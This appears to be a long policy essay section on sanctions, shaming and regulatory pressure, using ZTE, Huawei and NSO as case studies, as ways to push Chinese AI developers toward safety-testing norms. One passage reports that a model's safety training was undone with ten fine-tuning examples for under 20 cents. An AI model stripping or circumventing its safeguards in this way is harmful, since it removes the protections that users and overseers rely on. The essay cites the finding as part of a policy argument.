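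How the accused responds depends partly on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation, and partly on its resources. A poor state recovering from war may have little choice but to conform, while a powerful one can ignore the shame. A Chinese developer with a large home market and a supportive government has the means to refuse. Whether it shares the norm depends on the accusation. BIS accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's army. Zhipu could accept that developers should test their models and still see nothing wrong with helping its own country's army.

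Goffman also thought that a stigma linked to an attribute is harder to shed than one linked to behaviour, and a "spoiled" identity can outlast the behaviour that caused it. A Chinese developer accused of hiding test results can publish them, but it can't change its nationality. This is a social reason to prefer conduct-based criteria, in addition to the calculation about penalties in the previous section.

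West Germany is the best evidence that stigma can lead to acceptance of shared norms, but much of its readmission came before its fullest reckoning with the Nazi past. The Allies at first discouraged their soldiers from mixing with Germans, and did not relax the rule against speaking to children until June 1945. West Germany then helped to found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955, because the Cold War had given Western governments a new enemy. The Nazi past did not become a serious political issue there until the 1980s. The case therefore supports inclusion at least as much as it supports shame. It also involved a military occupation, which gave the Allies direct control that a blacklist cannot provide.

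The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in an essay for Public Seminar that governments readily criticise rivals because they have little to lose and may damage the rival's standing. The target sees the criticism as an attack and has no valued friendship to protect by giving way. Its public resents the foreign pressure, so a leader who resists gains support. Terman told UChicago News that leaders who give in lose legitimacy at home. Criticism from allies is more persuasive, but governments hesitate to offend their allies, so they mostly shame rivals, who are the least likely to be persuaded.

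Terman's main example in the essay is a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, some versions of which carried the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a matter of national sovereignty, and politicians championed it for that reason. Parliament passed it unanimously, and President Museveni signed it in February 2014, although he seems to have preferred a more moderate solution. Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the law that August because parliament had lacked a quorum. Chayes and Chayes report a contrasting case from the 1970s, when American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build nuclear reprocessing facilities. Both countries relied on American protection, as one would expect from Terman's theory.

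When the United States puts a Chinese developer on a sanctions list, the penalty clearly comes from a rival. Giving safety information to Americans could then look disloyal, even to managers who had wanted to share it. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, expects anger and resistance especially when cultural outsiders seem to condemn local practices, but a dispute about model testing may not arouse the same feelings as one about sexuality. Terman says in *State shaming often ineffective*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, that shaming fails when the target does not share the norm. If Chinese officials and developers already want models to be safe, they have less reason to defy the norm itself, though they may still refuse to let an American agency enforce it.

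Companies also have different audiences from presidents. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026) describes how a sex technology start-up used digital media to turn stigma back on the organisers of a large trade show after they withdrew the company's innovation award. This shows that companies can reverse a stigma as states do, but it is only one case, and the start-up was fighting a trade show, not a government that could cut off its supplies.

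Backlash is also hard to tell apart from weak punishment. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines the attempt to stigmatise Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, which did not prevent the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia tried to reverse the stigma, but the study also attributes the failure to the governments opposed to Russia, which struggled to stay united and to impose a large enough loss of status and money. Someone who saw only the failure could conclude that the sanctions were either too harsh or too mild. To show that a listing caused a backlash, a researcher would need evidence that the developer or its government became less cooperative than before, and that milder treatment would have avoided this.

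### Building substitutes

Sanctions may also drive away a developer that feels no resentment. Suppose a developer buys American chips because they are better and cheaper than Chinese ones, and a listing cuts off the supply or makes the developer fear that it will. The developer and its government now have a reason to pay for Chinese chips that they would otherwise have considered poor value. As Chinese chipmakers gain customers, their chips improve, and the next threat to withhold American chips is less frightening, which lowers *L* in the compliance inequality. The same could happen with software, scientific conferences and standards bodies, and a developer that had moved to Chinese versions of all of these would have fewer reasons to care about norms made elsewhere.

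*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of part of this argument. It covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Such models appeal to people who fear losing access to foreign ones. Jin and colleagues counted "forks" (personal copies of a project that a programmer can change) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared projects related to language models in China and the United States around major American policy events, including new export controls.

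Around these events, the average Chinese project gained 0.143 more forks (copies) a week, or about one every seven weeks, against 0.012 for the average American project. The difference was greatest around controls that directly limited computing power. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently.

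These figures measure interest in open software and the topics of research papers. They do not show that sanctions caused either change, and Jin and colleagues write only that containment is "associated with" the rise of open models. China was promoting open-source technology before the chip controls, and its 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans had already made self-reliance a national priority. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the October 2022 controls, which drew programmers to language models for reasons unrelated to export law. American programmers are an imperfect comparison because their industry was further along.

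The findings are even weaker evidence that leverage has shrunk. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with earlier American restrictions, so it had not replaced American hardware. Models may be easier to replace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If so, withholding American models would have done Chinese companies little harm at that point, but the figure doesn't show how much harm withholding chips would do.

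Building open models also does not necessarily take a developer away from shared norms. Foreign researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which may reveal more than a closed developer's safety report would. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so the two research communities had not separated. However, American patents contain almost no references to Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the models but prefer not to mention them, for legal or political reasons. They infer this from the lack of references, which could also mean that companies use the models less in products they patent.

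Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models could push their users towards places where nobody can supervise them. A person who could have used a monitored cloud service might instead run a downloaded copy at home or turn to a provider in a country with weaker rules. Gomes takes this risk seriously partly because safeguards are easy to remove. Researchers broke one model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Instead of restricting the models, Gomes would control the chips that run them and give people approved ways to use the models.

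His evidence for displacement comes from others' work on related problems. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in late 2024 and early 2025. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that some buyers evade chip controls and some employees disobey their employers. Neither compares supervised and unsupervised use before and after a government restricted an open-weight model, so the claim that such a restriction reduces safety remains a prediction.

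Supporters of sanctions can reasonably reply to the substitution argument that if Beijing intended to replace American technology anyway, Washington was going to lose its leverage and might as well use it first. The question then is how much sanctions speed up that loss. Suppose Chinese chips would have caught up in ten years without sanctions and will now catch up in six (these numbers are invented, and the studies above don't provide real ones). Washington can partly deny China American chips for up to six years, but it gives up the last four years in which it could have bargained. That may be worthwhile if the aim is to slow China down, but less so if the important agreement on AI norms comes in year eight.

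### Persuading first and punishing later

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the main attempt to combine help with punishment. They observed that companies have mixed motives. A regulator that starts with heavy penalties will antagonise managers who would have complied willingly, but cynical managers will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Since the regulator can't tell in advance which kind of manager it faces, it should base its response on how the company behaves.

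They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the company to comply. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or withdraws the company's licence. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to comply. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion at the bottom more effective, because managers know what may follow if they ignore a polite request. This fits the enforcement view that punishment must be credible, and it also lets the regulator try the managerial school's remedies before penalising anyone.

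For a testing norm, a government could first ask a developer for its test results and offer help with the methods. If the developer refused, the government could warn it publicly, then bar it from public contracts, and only later restrict its access to chips. The American measures in the first section look like the steps of such a pyramid, but different agencies run them for different purposes, and no rule requires them to try the mild measures first. BIS could put Zhipu under a presumption of denial for every item BIS controls without first asking the company to change anything.

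Ayres and Braithwaite were writing mainly about regulators that deal repeatedly with companies in their own country and can send inspectors. An American agency can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing without permission, so it may not know when to escalate or when to relent. On Terman's account, its requests are also less persuasive from the start because they come from a rival. China's own regulators could take the early steps more easily, if Beijing shared the norm and wanted to enforce it. Gradual escalation also takes time, and a developer that publishes a dangerous open-weight model while the government is still drafting its warning can't recall the copies. The slower the government escalates, the more time the developer has to find other suppliers before the government imposes the penalty it was counting on.

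## What does the record of sanctions and shaming against states show?

Governments have sanctioned and publicly criticised one another often enough for researchers to count the results. None of the counts concerns AI, but they test several claims from the theories above, including the claim that rivals are hard to persuade. The counts also conflict, mostly because researchers define success differently.

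### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, made the most widely cited count of how often sanctions succeed. They studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, which yielded 204 observations because some cases had several aims. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Partly achieving a goal with substantial help from sanctions therefore counted as a success (3 × 3), but a complete victory to which sanctions contributed little did not (4 × 2).

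By this measure, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent, were successes. Modest demands, such as releasing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Attempts to change a regime, weaken an army or force another major change of policy succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Asking a country to have its AI models tested looks like a modest demand by comparison, while asking it to give up military AI looks like a major one. However, Hufbauer and colleagues sometimes class a demand as major because the target takes it more seriously than the sender does, so whether a testing rule counts as modest would depend on Beijing's view as well as Washington's.

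Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between governments that were friendly before the dispute, but in only 19 per cent between antagonistic ones. Even modest demands succeeded only 13 per cent of the time between antagonists. Seven of the nine successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that friends have more trade and goodwill to lose, and worry less that giving in once will weaken them in later disputes. Autocracies also gave way less often than democracies, in 28 per cent of cases compared with 47 per cent.

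Those figures are discouraging for American sanctions meant to change Chinese policy, but they are rough. Only 43 cases involved modest demands, so dividing them by how warm relations were leaves small groups. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the study, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data are qualitative, the cases vary greatly and the statistical models fit the outcomes only loosely.

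Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, objected to what the study counted as a success. He reexamined the 40 successes, out of 115 cases, reported in the study's previous edition. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Only five cases passed. In 18 of the others Pape thought force had decided the outcome, in eight the target had made no meaningful concession, and six were ordinary trade disputes. He could not determine the cause in the remaining three.

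Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. India imposed sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948 and then conquered it in four days. In 1925 the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions against Greece and sent a naval force instead. The case of Rhodesia is less clear. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions from 1965, and white rule ended in 1979, after guerrillas had begun operating from neighbouring Mozambique. Pape credits the guerrillas. But the earlier study estimated that the sanctions cost Rhodesia 13 per cent of its national output, and a loss of that size very likely made a long war harder to sustain.

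Pape's method could also lower the success rate but not raise it, because he re-examined only the claimed successes. He wanted to know whether sanctions work by themselves, and did not try to measure whether they add anything to diplomacy or military pressure, which a government planning to combine them needs to know.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much larger set of 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed any. The paper's loosest definition of success yields one and a half times as many successes as its strictest.

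| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The sender did better than the target out of the settlement | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |
| The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |

Nearly half of these cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude, so the higher figures are weak evidence about sanctions over security. On the strict definition, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 per cent of the time and those by one country 31 per cent. This seems to favour joint action over the American lists, which the US government writes alone, though the gap may partly reflect that governments find it easier to agree on targets that are already weak or isolated. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that cooperation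 made little difference when the demand was modest.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Djankov and Su (2024) find that sanctions over human rights, democratic stability or the quality of regulation tend to fail. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, combined 37 studies because almost four decades of research had produced no consensus on what makes sanctions succeed, or even on whether the main factors make success more or less likely. The two large datasets end in 2000 and 2005, so they miss recent growth in sanctions. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025) report in *Economic Sanctions* that the number of sanctions programmes in force has risen sharply from about 200 a decade ago.

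### The successes that nobody counts

A low success rate for sanctions can be misleading even if everyone agrees on what counts as success. Suppose that 100 governments are considering a forbidden weapons programme (the numbers are invented), and a powerful state credibly threatens them all with sanctions. Sixty drop the idea because of the threat. The state sanctions the other 40, and 10 of those stop once the sanctions hurt. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find 10 successes in 40 cases, or 25 per cent, although the policy has prevented or ended 70 programmes out of 100.

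If the powerful state had instead imposed its sanctions without warning, all 100 governments would have started their programmes and suffered the penalty. If the same seventy then gave way, the researcher would report a success rate of 70 per cent. The threat makes the policy look worse because of what economists call a selection effect, in which the easiest cases drop out before the researcher starts counting.

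Defenders of sanctions can misuse this argument. If the 60 governments had never seriously meant to start a programme, the researcher would still find 10 successes in 40 cases, but the policy would have stopped only 10 programmes. A success rate of 25 per cent is therefore compatible with either strong deterrence or none.

The larger dataset gives some sign that the threat of sanctions accounts for part of their effect. Of the 576 successes on its broadest definition, 262 came before anyone imposed sanctions. If unknown outcomes count as failures, about 46 per cent of the cases that never went beyond a threat succeeded, against 37 per cent of those in which sanctions followed. Selection would produce a gap like this, but so would a tendency to make threats over smaller matters. The dataset also leaves out governments that behaved well because they expected to be threatened otherwise.

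To find cases where the threat of sanctions worked, a researcher has to study countries that might have broken the rule and didn't. The political scientist Nicholas Miller did this for nuclear weapons. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions against states seeking the bomb much more credible. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) finds that states that depended on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the policy changed, and it attributes most of the worldwide decline to deterrence. His article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) adds that sanctions over the same period failed to stop programmes already under way.

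In those years, most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers became more careful about what they exported. Miller's attention to dependence helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of the treaty, because the treaty's rules did not vary with a country's ties to the United States. But dependent countries often relied on American military protection as well as trade. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing an ally against a dangerous neighbour, a far heavier penalty than losing a supplier.

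Taiwan also shows how hard it can be to judge whether a threat worked. Pape counts American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a failure because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Chayes and Chayes credit American pressure with ending the reprocessing programme. Miller uses Taiwan as evidence that a credible threat can halt even an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. All three might agree that Taiwan made a commitment under pressure, but they differ over whether Taiwan kept it.

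### What follows public criticism

When the pressure is only verbal, governments are also more likely to promise change than to carry it out. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, compared public criticism of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 with their governments' later conduct. She measured criticism from Amnesty International, from *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and from the UN Commission on Human Rights. She looked separately at political rights, such as fair elections, and at political terror, which includes murder, torture and forced disappearance.

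After criticism, governments often improved political rights by holding elections or passing new laws, but they seldom stopped the terror, and some increased it. Hafner-Burton argues that a government may find it easier to change a law than to control its police or a militia, and that some rulers use violence to cancel out a reform. In 2008, for example, Robert Mugabe held an election in Zimbabwe while his supporters attacked the opposition until its candidate withdrew. An AI developer under public pressure could similarly publish a new safety policy while cutting testing time, and anyone who counted only the policy would record an improvement.

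Critics do not choose their targets at random, which complicates studies of whether shaming works. In 2000, eleven countries received the worst score for political terror, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty International criticised most, a list that included the United Kingdom and the United States. Powerful countries attract more criticism for reasons that have little to do with how badly they behave, and those reasons may also affect how they respond.

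Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) reports a more positive result. It examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression against later challenges after facing human rights criticism. Snyder describes the findings on shaming as mixed and the causes as hard to sort out.

Who does the criticising may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that allies persuade better than rivals. The best evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations on every UN member's human rights record and the member under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and the political scientist Erik Voeten examined more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds. Governments were more lenient towards countries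 with which they had close ties, such as an alliance or arms sales, but those countries were more likely to accept the criticism they did make.

Allies might ask for easier things. In separate work, Terman finds that rivals tend to raise sensitive issues that threaten a government's legitimacy, which any government would be reluctant to concede. Terman and Voeten partly address this problem by comparing recommendations with similar content. But they still measure acceptance, which requires very little of a government. Acceptance corresponds to making a commitment, and a government could accept every recommendation from its allies without carrying out any of them.

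The same pattern appears in the sanctions data, where friendly governments gave in more than twice as often as hostile ones. The finding is more believable because two different kinds of pressure gave similar results. For AI norms, it suggests that a request for testing might be more likely to succeed if it came from a government on good terms with Beijing, or from a body China already belongs to, rather than from the Commerce Department.

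### Libya and India

Libya's case shows that a state under sanctions can change course when governments offer it relief. Libya had been under American sanctions for decades and under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families. That December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then let in foreign inspectors and shipped out its nuclear equipment, and the United States ended most of its trade restrictions in 2004.

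Each Libyan concession brought relief, which is how the enforcement view says sanctions should work. But military force may also explain the concessions. The United States had bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in March 2003, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Hufbauer and colleagues list Libya among the successes against adversaries in which force played a part. Libya got the trade it bargained for, but its example became less persuasive to other governments because compliance had not kept its ruler safe. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

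India kept its nuclear weapons and still gained better access to nuclear trade. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first nuclear test, in 1974, prompted exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules later barred most nuclear trade with it. India tested again in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions, with little support from other countries, and lifted most of them within a few years. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rules. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to international inspection and repeated its pledge not to test.

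The exemption gave inspectors access to reactors that sanctions had not opened to them, and India has not tested since. But India had already announced a moratorium on tests in 1998, so the exemption can't be the only reason. The exemption also gave countries that had given up the bomb in exchange for nuclear trade a reason to complain, because India got the trade without giving up the bomb. Pakistan asked for the same treatment. A standards body that admitted a blacklisted AI developer in return for partial disclosure would face a similar complaint from developers that disclose everything.

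The terms India and Libya got may reflect their power more than the methods other governments used, so the two cases are not a fair test of pressure against accommodation. India was a large democracy that Washington wanted as a partner against China, while Libya was small and isolated. China resembles India more than Libya because it is too large for most countries to isolate, but Washington has no comparable wish to make it a partner.

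Both cases involved relief that the target could see and use. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and spell out which business becomes lawful afterwards. He also warns against holding back relief until a country has changed its behaviour on many unrelated issues. A developer would have little to gain from improving its testing if Washington then asked for concessions on Taiwan.

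### From states to companies

The success rates do not apply to companies. The 34 per cent rate describes a particular mix of wars, coups and trade disputes, and nobody knows what the equivalent mix would be for AI developers. The selection problem still applies in full, because it arises from how cases enter the sample. A study of Zhipu and the other listed developers would miss any company that changed its conduct to avoid being listed.

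Companies may yield to pressure more easily than states in some respects. Pape thinks nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal before they let their government yield to foreigners. Shareholders are usually less patient and can sell their shares or replace the managers, and customers can leave. A developer that sells to banks in Europe or Singapore has a commercial reason to answer an accusation about safety, though one that sells mainly to the Chinese government may not. Pressure should therefore be more effective on companies with foreign sales, provided they have the power to meet the demand.

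A developer often won't have that power. If Beijing forbids it to share its test results, pressure on the developer is really pressure on the Chinese government, and the findings about rivals and autocracies apply. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, expects autocracies to resist foreign pressure more often than democracies because they control public resources and need to satisfy only a small group of supporters. Such a government can also subsidise a sanctioned company, which gives its managers a financial reason to resist even if they aren't patriotic.

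Miller's results apply only partly to AI developers. The sanctions he studied worked best on countries that depended on the United States and had not yet begun a nuclear weapons programme. Chinese developers still want American chips, but they do not rely on American protection, and their frontier programmes are well under way. The closer parallel may be a young company in a friendly country that has yet to decide how carefully to test its models. For sanctions to deter it, the company would need to know in advance which conduct brings a penalty, as would-be nuclear states did once Congress wrote the penalties into law.

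Access to substitutes matters at least as much for companies as for states. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work when the sender can bear their cost, can credibly promise to lift them if the target complies, and can limit the target's access to other markets and technologies. He adds that gradual escalation and weak enforcement have let targets adapt instead of complying. This strengthens the objection that Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid gives a developer time to find other suppliers. A government that wants to try persuasion first might reduce this problem by announcing the final penalty and its date at the start, though the developer could use the notice to stock up on chips.

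## What happened when other technology companies were singled out?

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, accepted a seven-year ban on receiving American exports. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to suspend the ban as long as ZTE kept the terms of a settlement. ZTE therefore had more than a year's notice of the penalty that nearly closed it in 2018. The case is a test of whether specific demands and a way back into the market make a company comply.

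British officials oversaw years of inspections of Huawei's software before the government ordered its equipment out of the country's 5G networks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, because of how its customers had used its product. The important questions in each case are what the government demanded, whether the company could end the measure by complying, what the company then did, and whether wider norms followed.

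### ZTE and the price of returning

Between January 2010 and March 2016, ZTE sent American network equipment worth $32 million to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, according to TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions*. A BIS order published in the Federal Register (2018) describes a team of employees who spent early 2016 destroying records to hide the Iranian business. ZTE made each of them sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000. The company also deceived its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed false statements to investigators.

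BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 (Fortune, 2017), and the company settled a year later. It pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS suspended the export ban and $300 million of the penalties on the condition that ZTE commit no further violations, submit six audits of its compliance with export law and answer BIS's questions truthfully. These demands were specific, and ZTE could keep buying American parts by meeting them.

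ZTE broke the terms in a small way, by misreporting how it had disciplined staff. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the government that it had disciplined, or would soon discipline, 39 employees for their part in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for details of their jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the reprimands described in the first letter, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April.

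ZTE asked BIS why it would have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS dismissed the question, but it matters to anyone who expects penalties to work. In the compliance inequality, *c* was tiny and *L* was close to fatal, so ZTE should have complied unless it thought BIS was very unlikely to find out. It may have thought so, having misled investigators for years. Or the managers who paid the bonuses may have been looking after colleagues without weighing the risk to the company. Either way, the threat alone did not keep ZTE honest, and BIS learned the truth only after it asked for the records.

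ZTE responded much faster once the ban took effect. The ban cut it off from about a third of the hardware, software and components it used to make a smartphone, according to PhoneArena's *ZTE replaces its top executives and board*. In early May, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) reports.

On 8 June 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a new settlement with ZTE. ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would get back after ten years without a violation. It also had to replace its board and top executives, and to retain for ten years a team of compliance coordinators chosen by BIS and answerable to it. JD Supra lists nine audit reports among the other terms. ZTE met the payment and escrow terms within five weeks, and BIS ended the ban on 13 July, according to its *Order Terminating Denial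 Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). BIS could impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms again.

This is good evidence that a company that depends on American parts will meet specific demands once a ban has started to hurt. It is weaker evidence for the value of offering a way to get a ban lifted, because ZTE could have avoided the ban by complying with the 2017 settlement and lied anyway. The demands ZTE met so quickly were also easy to check, since BIS could see the money arrive and the directors leave. It is much harder to observe whether ZTE's staff now tell the truth about exports, and outsiders can't easily judge because the coordinators report to BIS.

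ZTE's return to business also owed a lot to politics. BIS's April order ran until March 2025 and offered no early release. On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. According to Thompson Hine, he did so against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials. ZTE still had to pay a penalty, but another company could reasonably conclude that its government's influence in Washington mattered more than its own conduct.

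Paying the settlement did not restore ZTE to ordinary treatment either. American lawmakers planned to overturn it, The Express Tribune reported. They failed, but in August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, designated the company a national security threat. ZTE could not lift either measure by keeping its promises to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

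There is no public sign that BIS has reimposed the export ban, which could reflect either better compliance or undetected violations. Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle allegations of foreign bribery. ZTE confirmed that it was in talks with the Justice Department and said it would defend its rights, according to Rubenfeld (2025), in *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*. The allegations are years old and concern bribery, so they are poor evidence that ZTE resumed breaking export rules after 2018, but they suggest that a settlement over one kind of misconduct may not address others.

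Huawei fought similar accusations about Iran in court. After a three-month trial, a jury convicted it and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The verdict came more than eight years after ZTE signed its second settlement. By settling with ZTE, the US government got a monitor and a new board at the company much sooner than it could have through a trial, though Huawei faced additional charges and was much larger, with more means to resist.

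Neither prosecution created a shared norm. Both enforced American export law, which many Chinese companies regard as a foreign government's rules. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in 2017 that the first ZTE settlement was "putting the world on notice". Other companies may have become more careful as a result, but ZTE was still sending the government false statements four months later.

### Years of inspection in Britain

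Britain at first gave Huawei special scrutiny but did not exclude it. In 2010 the company opened and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined the software in equipment Huawei sold to British telecoms operators. From 2014 an oversight board that included British intelligence officials reviewed the centre's work and advised the government's National Security Adviser each year.

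The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concludes that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offers only "limited assurance" on the same point.

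The HCSEC Oversight Board said that the oversight process had exposed the concerns about Huawei's software by working properly, so inspectors may have found faults that were already there rather than a decline in quality. But Huawei was slow to fix the faults. In 2019 the board reported "no material progress" on the problems from the year before, and warned that officials would struggle to manage the risks of future Huawei products until the company repaired the underlying defects in its software engineering.

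Many attackers could have exploited the defects, according to DW, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think that Chinese state interference had caused them. The complaint was therefore about the quality of Huawei's work, which the company could in principle improve. Huawei (2019) replied that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" (hidden ways into its equipment), and set out a timetable for reform. TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* reports that the company had committed $2 billion over five years. The board said it had not yet seen anything to give it confidence that Huawei could carry out the plan.

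A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) found "limited progress" and again gave only limited assurance, though it added that this did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than before. The technical ability of the centre's staff rose in 2019, and auditors from Ernst & Young had no major concern about their independence from Huawei's headquarters, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The arrangement found and published faults effectively but was poor at getting Huawei to repair them.

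Weak penalties may explain the slow repairs. The oversight board could advise ministers, but it couldn't fine Huawei. In January 2020, after two critical reports, the government still allowed the company to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G and full-fibre networks. Huawei could see that it had lost some trust over the faults but not yet its place in the market. Lack of capacity could explain the slow repairs equally well, since changing how a huge company writes software takes years, and the board was judging a five-year programme near its start. A heavier penalty might have made managers try harder without speeding up the engineering much.

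Britain never tested this, because the severe penalty it eventually imposed had little to do with the repairs. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers attributed the change to new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. They said that Huawei would have to use unfamiliar components, and that British officials could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

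Huawei could not have reversed that decision by fixing its code. In the compliance model, an American decision had raised *q<sub>c</sub>*, the chance of being penalized despite complying. The removal also took away most of Huawei's commercial reason to comply, though operators would keep using its older equipment for years.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 later gave all British public telecoms providers legal duties to secure their networks, backed by large fines, and let ministers restrict named vendors. The inspectors' findings probably helped make the case for general duties. But Washington and the government's own members of parliament were also pressing the government over Huawei, so it might well have legislated without them.

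### NSO Group and the rules on spyware

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, software that lets a government secretly take over a target's phone. In November 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NSO on the Entity List, along with its Israeli competitor Candiru and companies from Russia and Singapore. BIS's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that NSO and Candiru had supplied spyware to foreign governments. CyberScoop's *Commerce Department blacklists controversial spyware company NSO Group* reported that those governments had used it against officials, journalists, business people, activists and academics.

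NSO was listed for conduct it could change by choosing its customers more carefully. But BIS set no public conditions for removal, whereas ZTE knew how much it had to pay. Although NSO could petition to leave the list, it did not know which customers it would have to drop or how to prove that the rest behaved well.

NSO said it was dismayed by the decision and had already ended contracts with agencies that misused its products. Like Zhipu, it accepted the norm but denied that it deserved the label. It has also spent heavily to get the decision reversed. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, some of it from before the listing, and at least $190,000 more in 2025. In November 2025, NSO announced that David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, would become its chairman. He has promised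 to use his ties to the administration to help rebuild the company's American business. In March 2026, NSO was still trying to get off the list.

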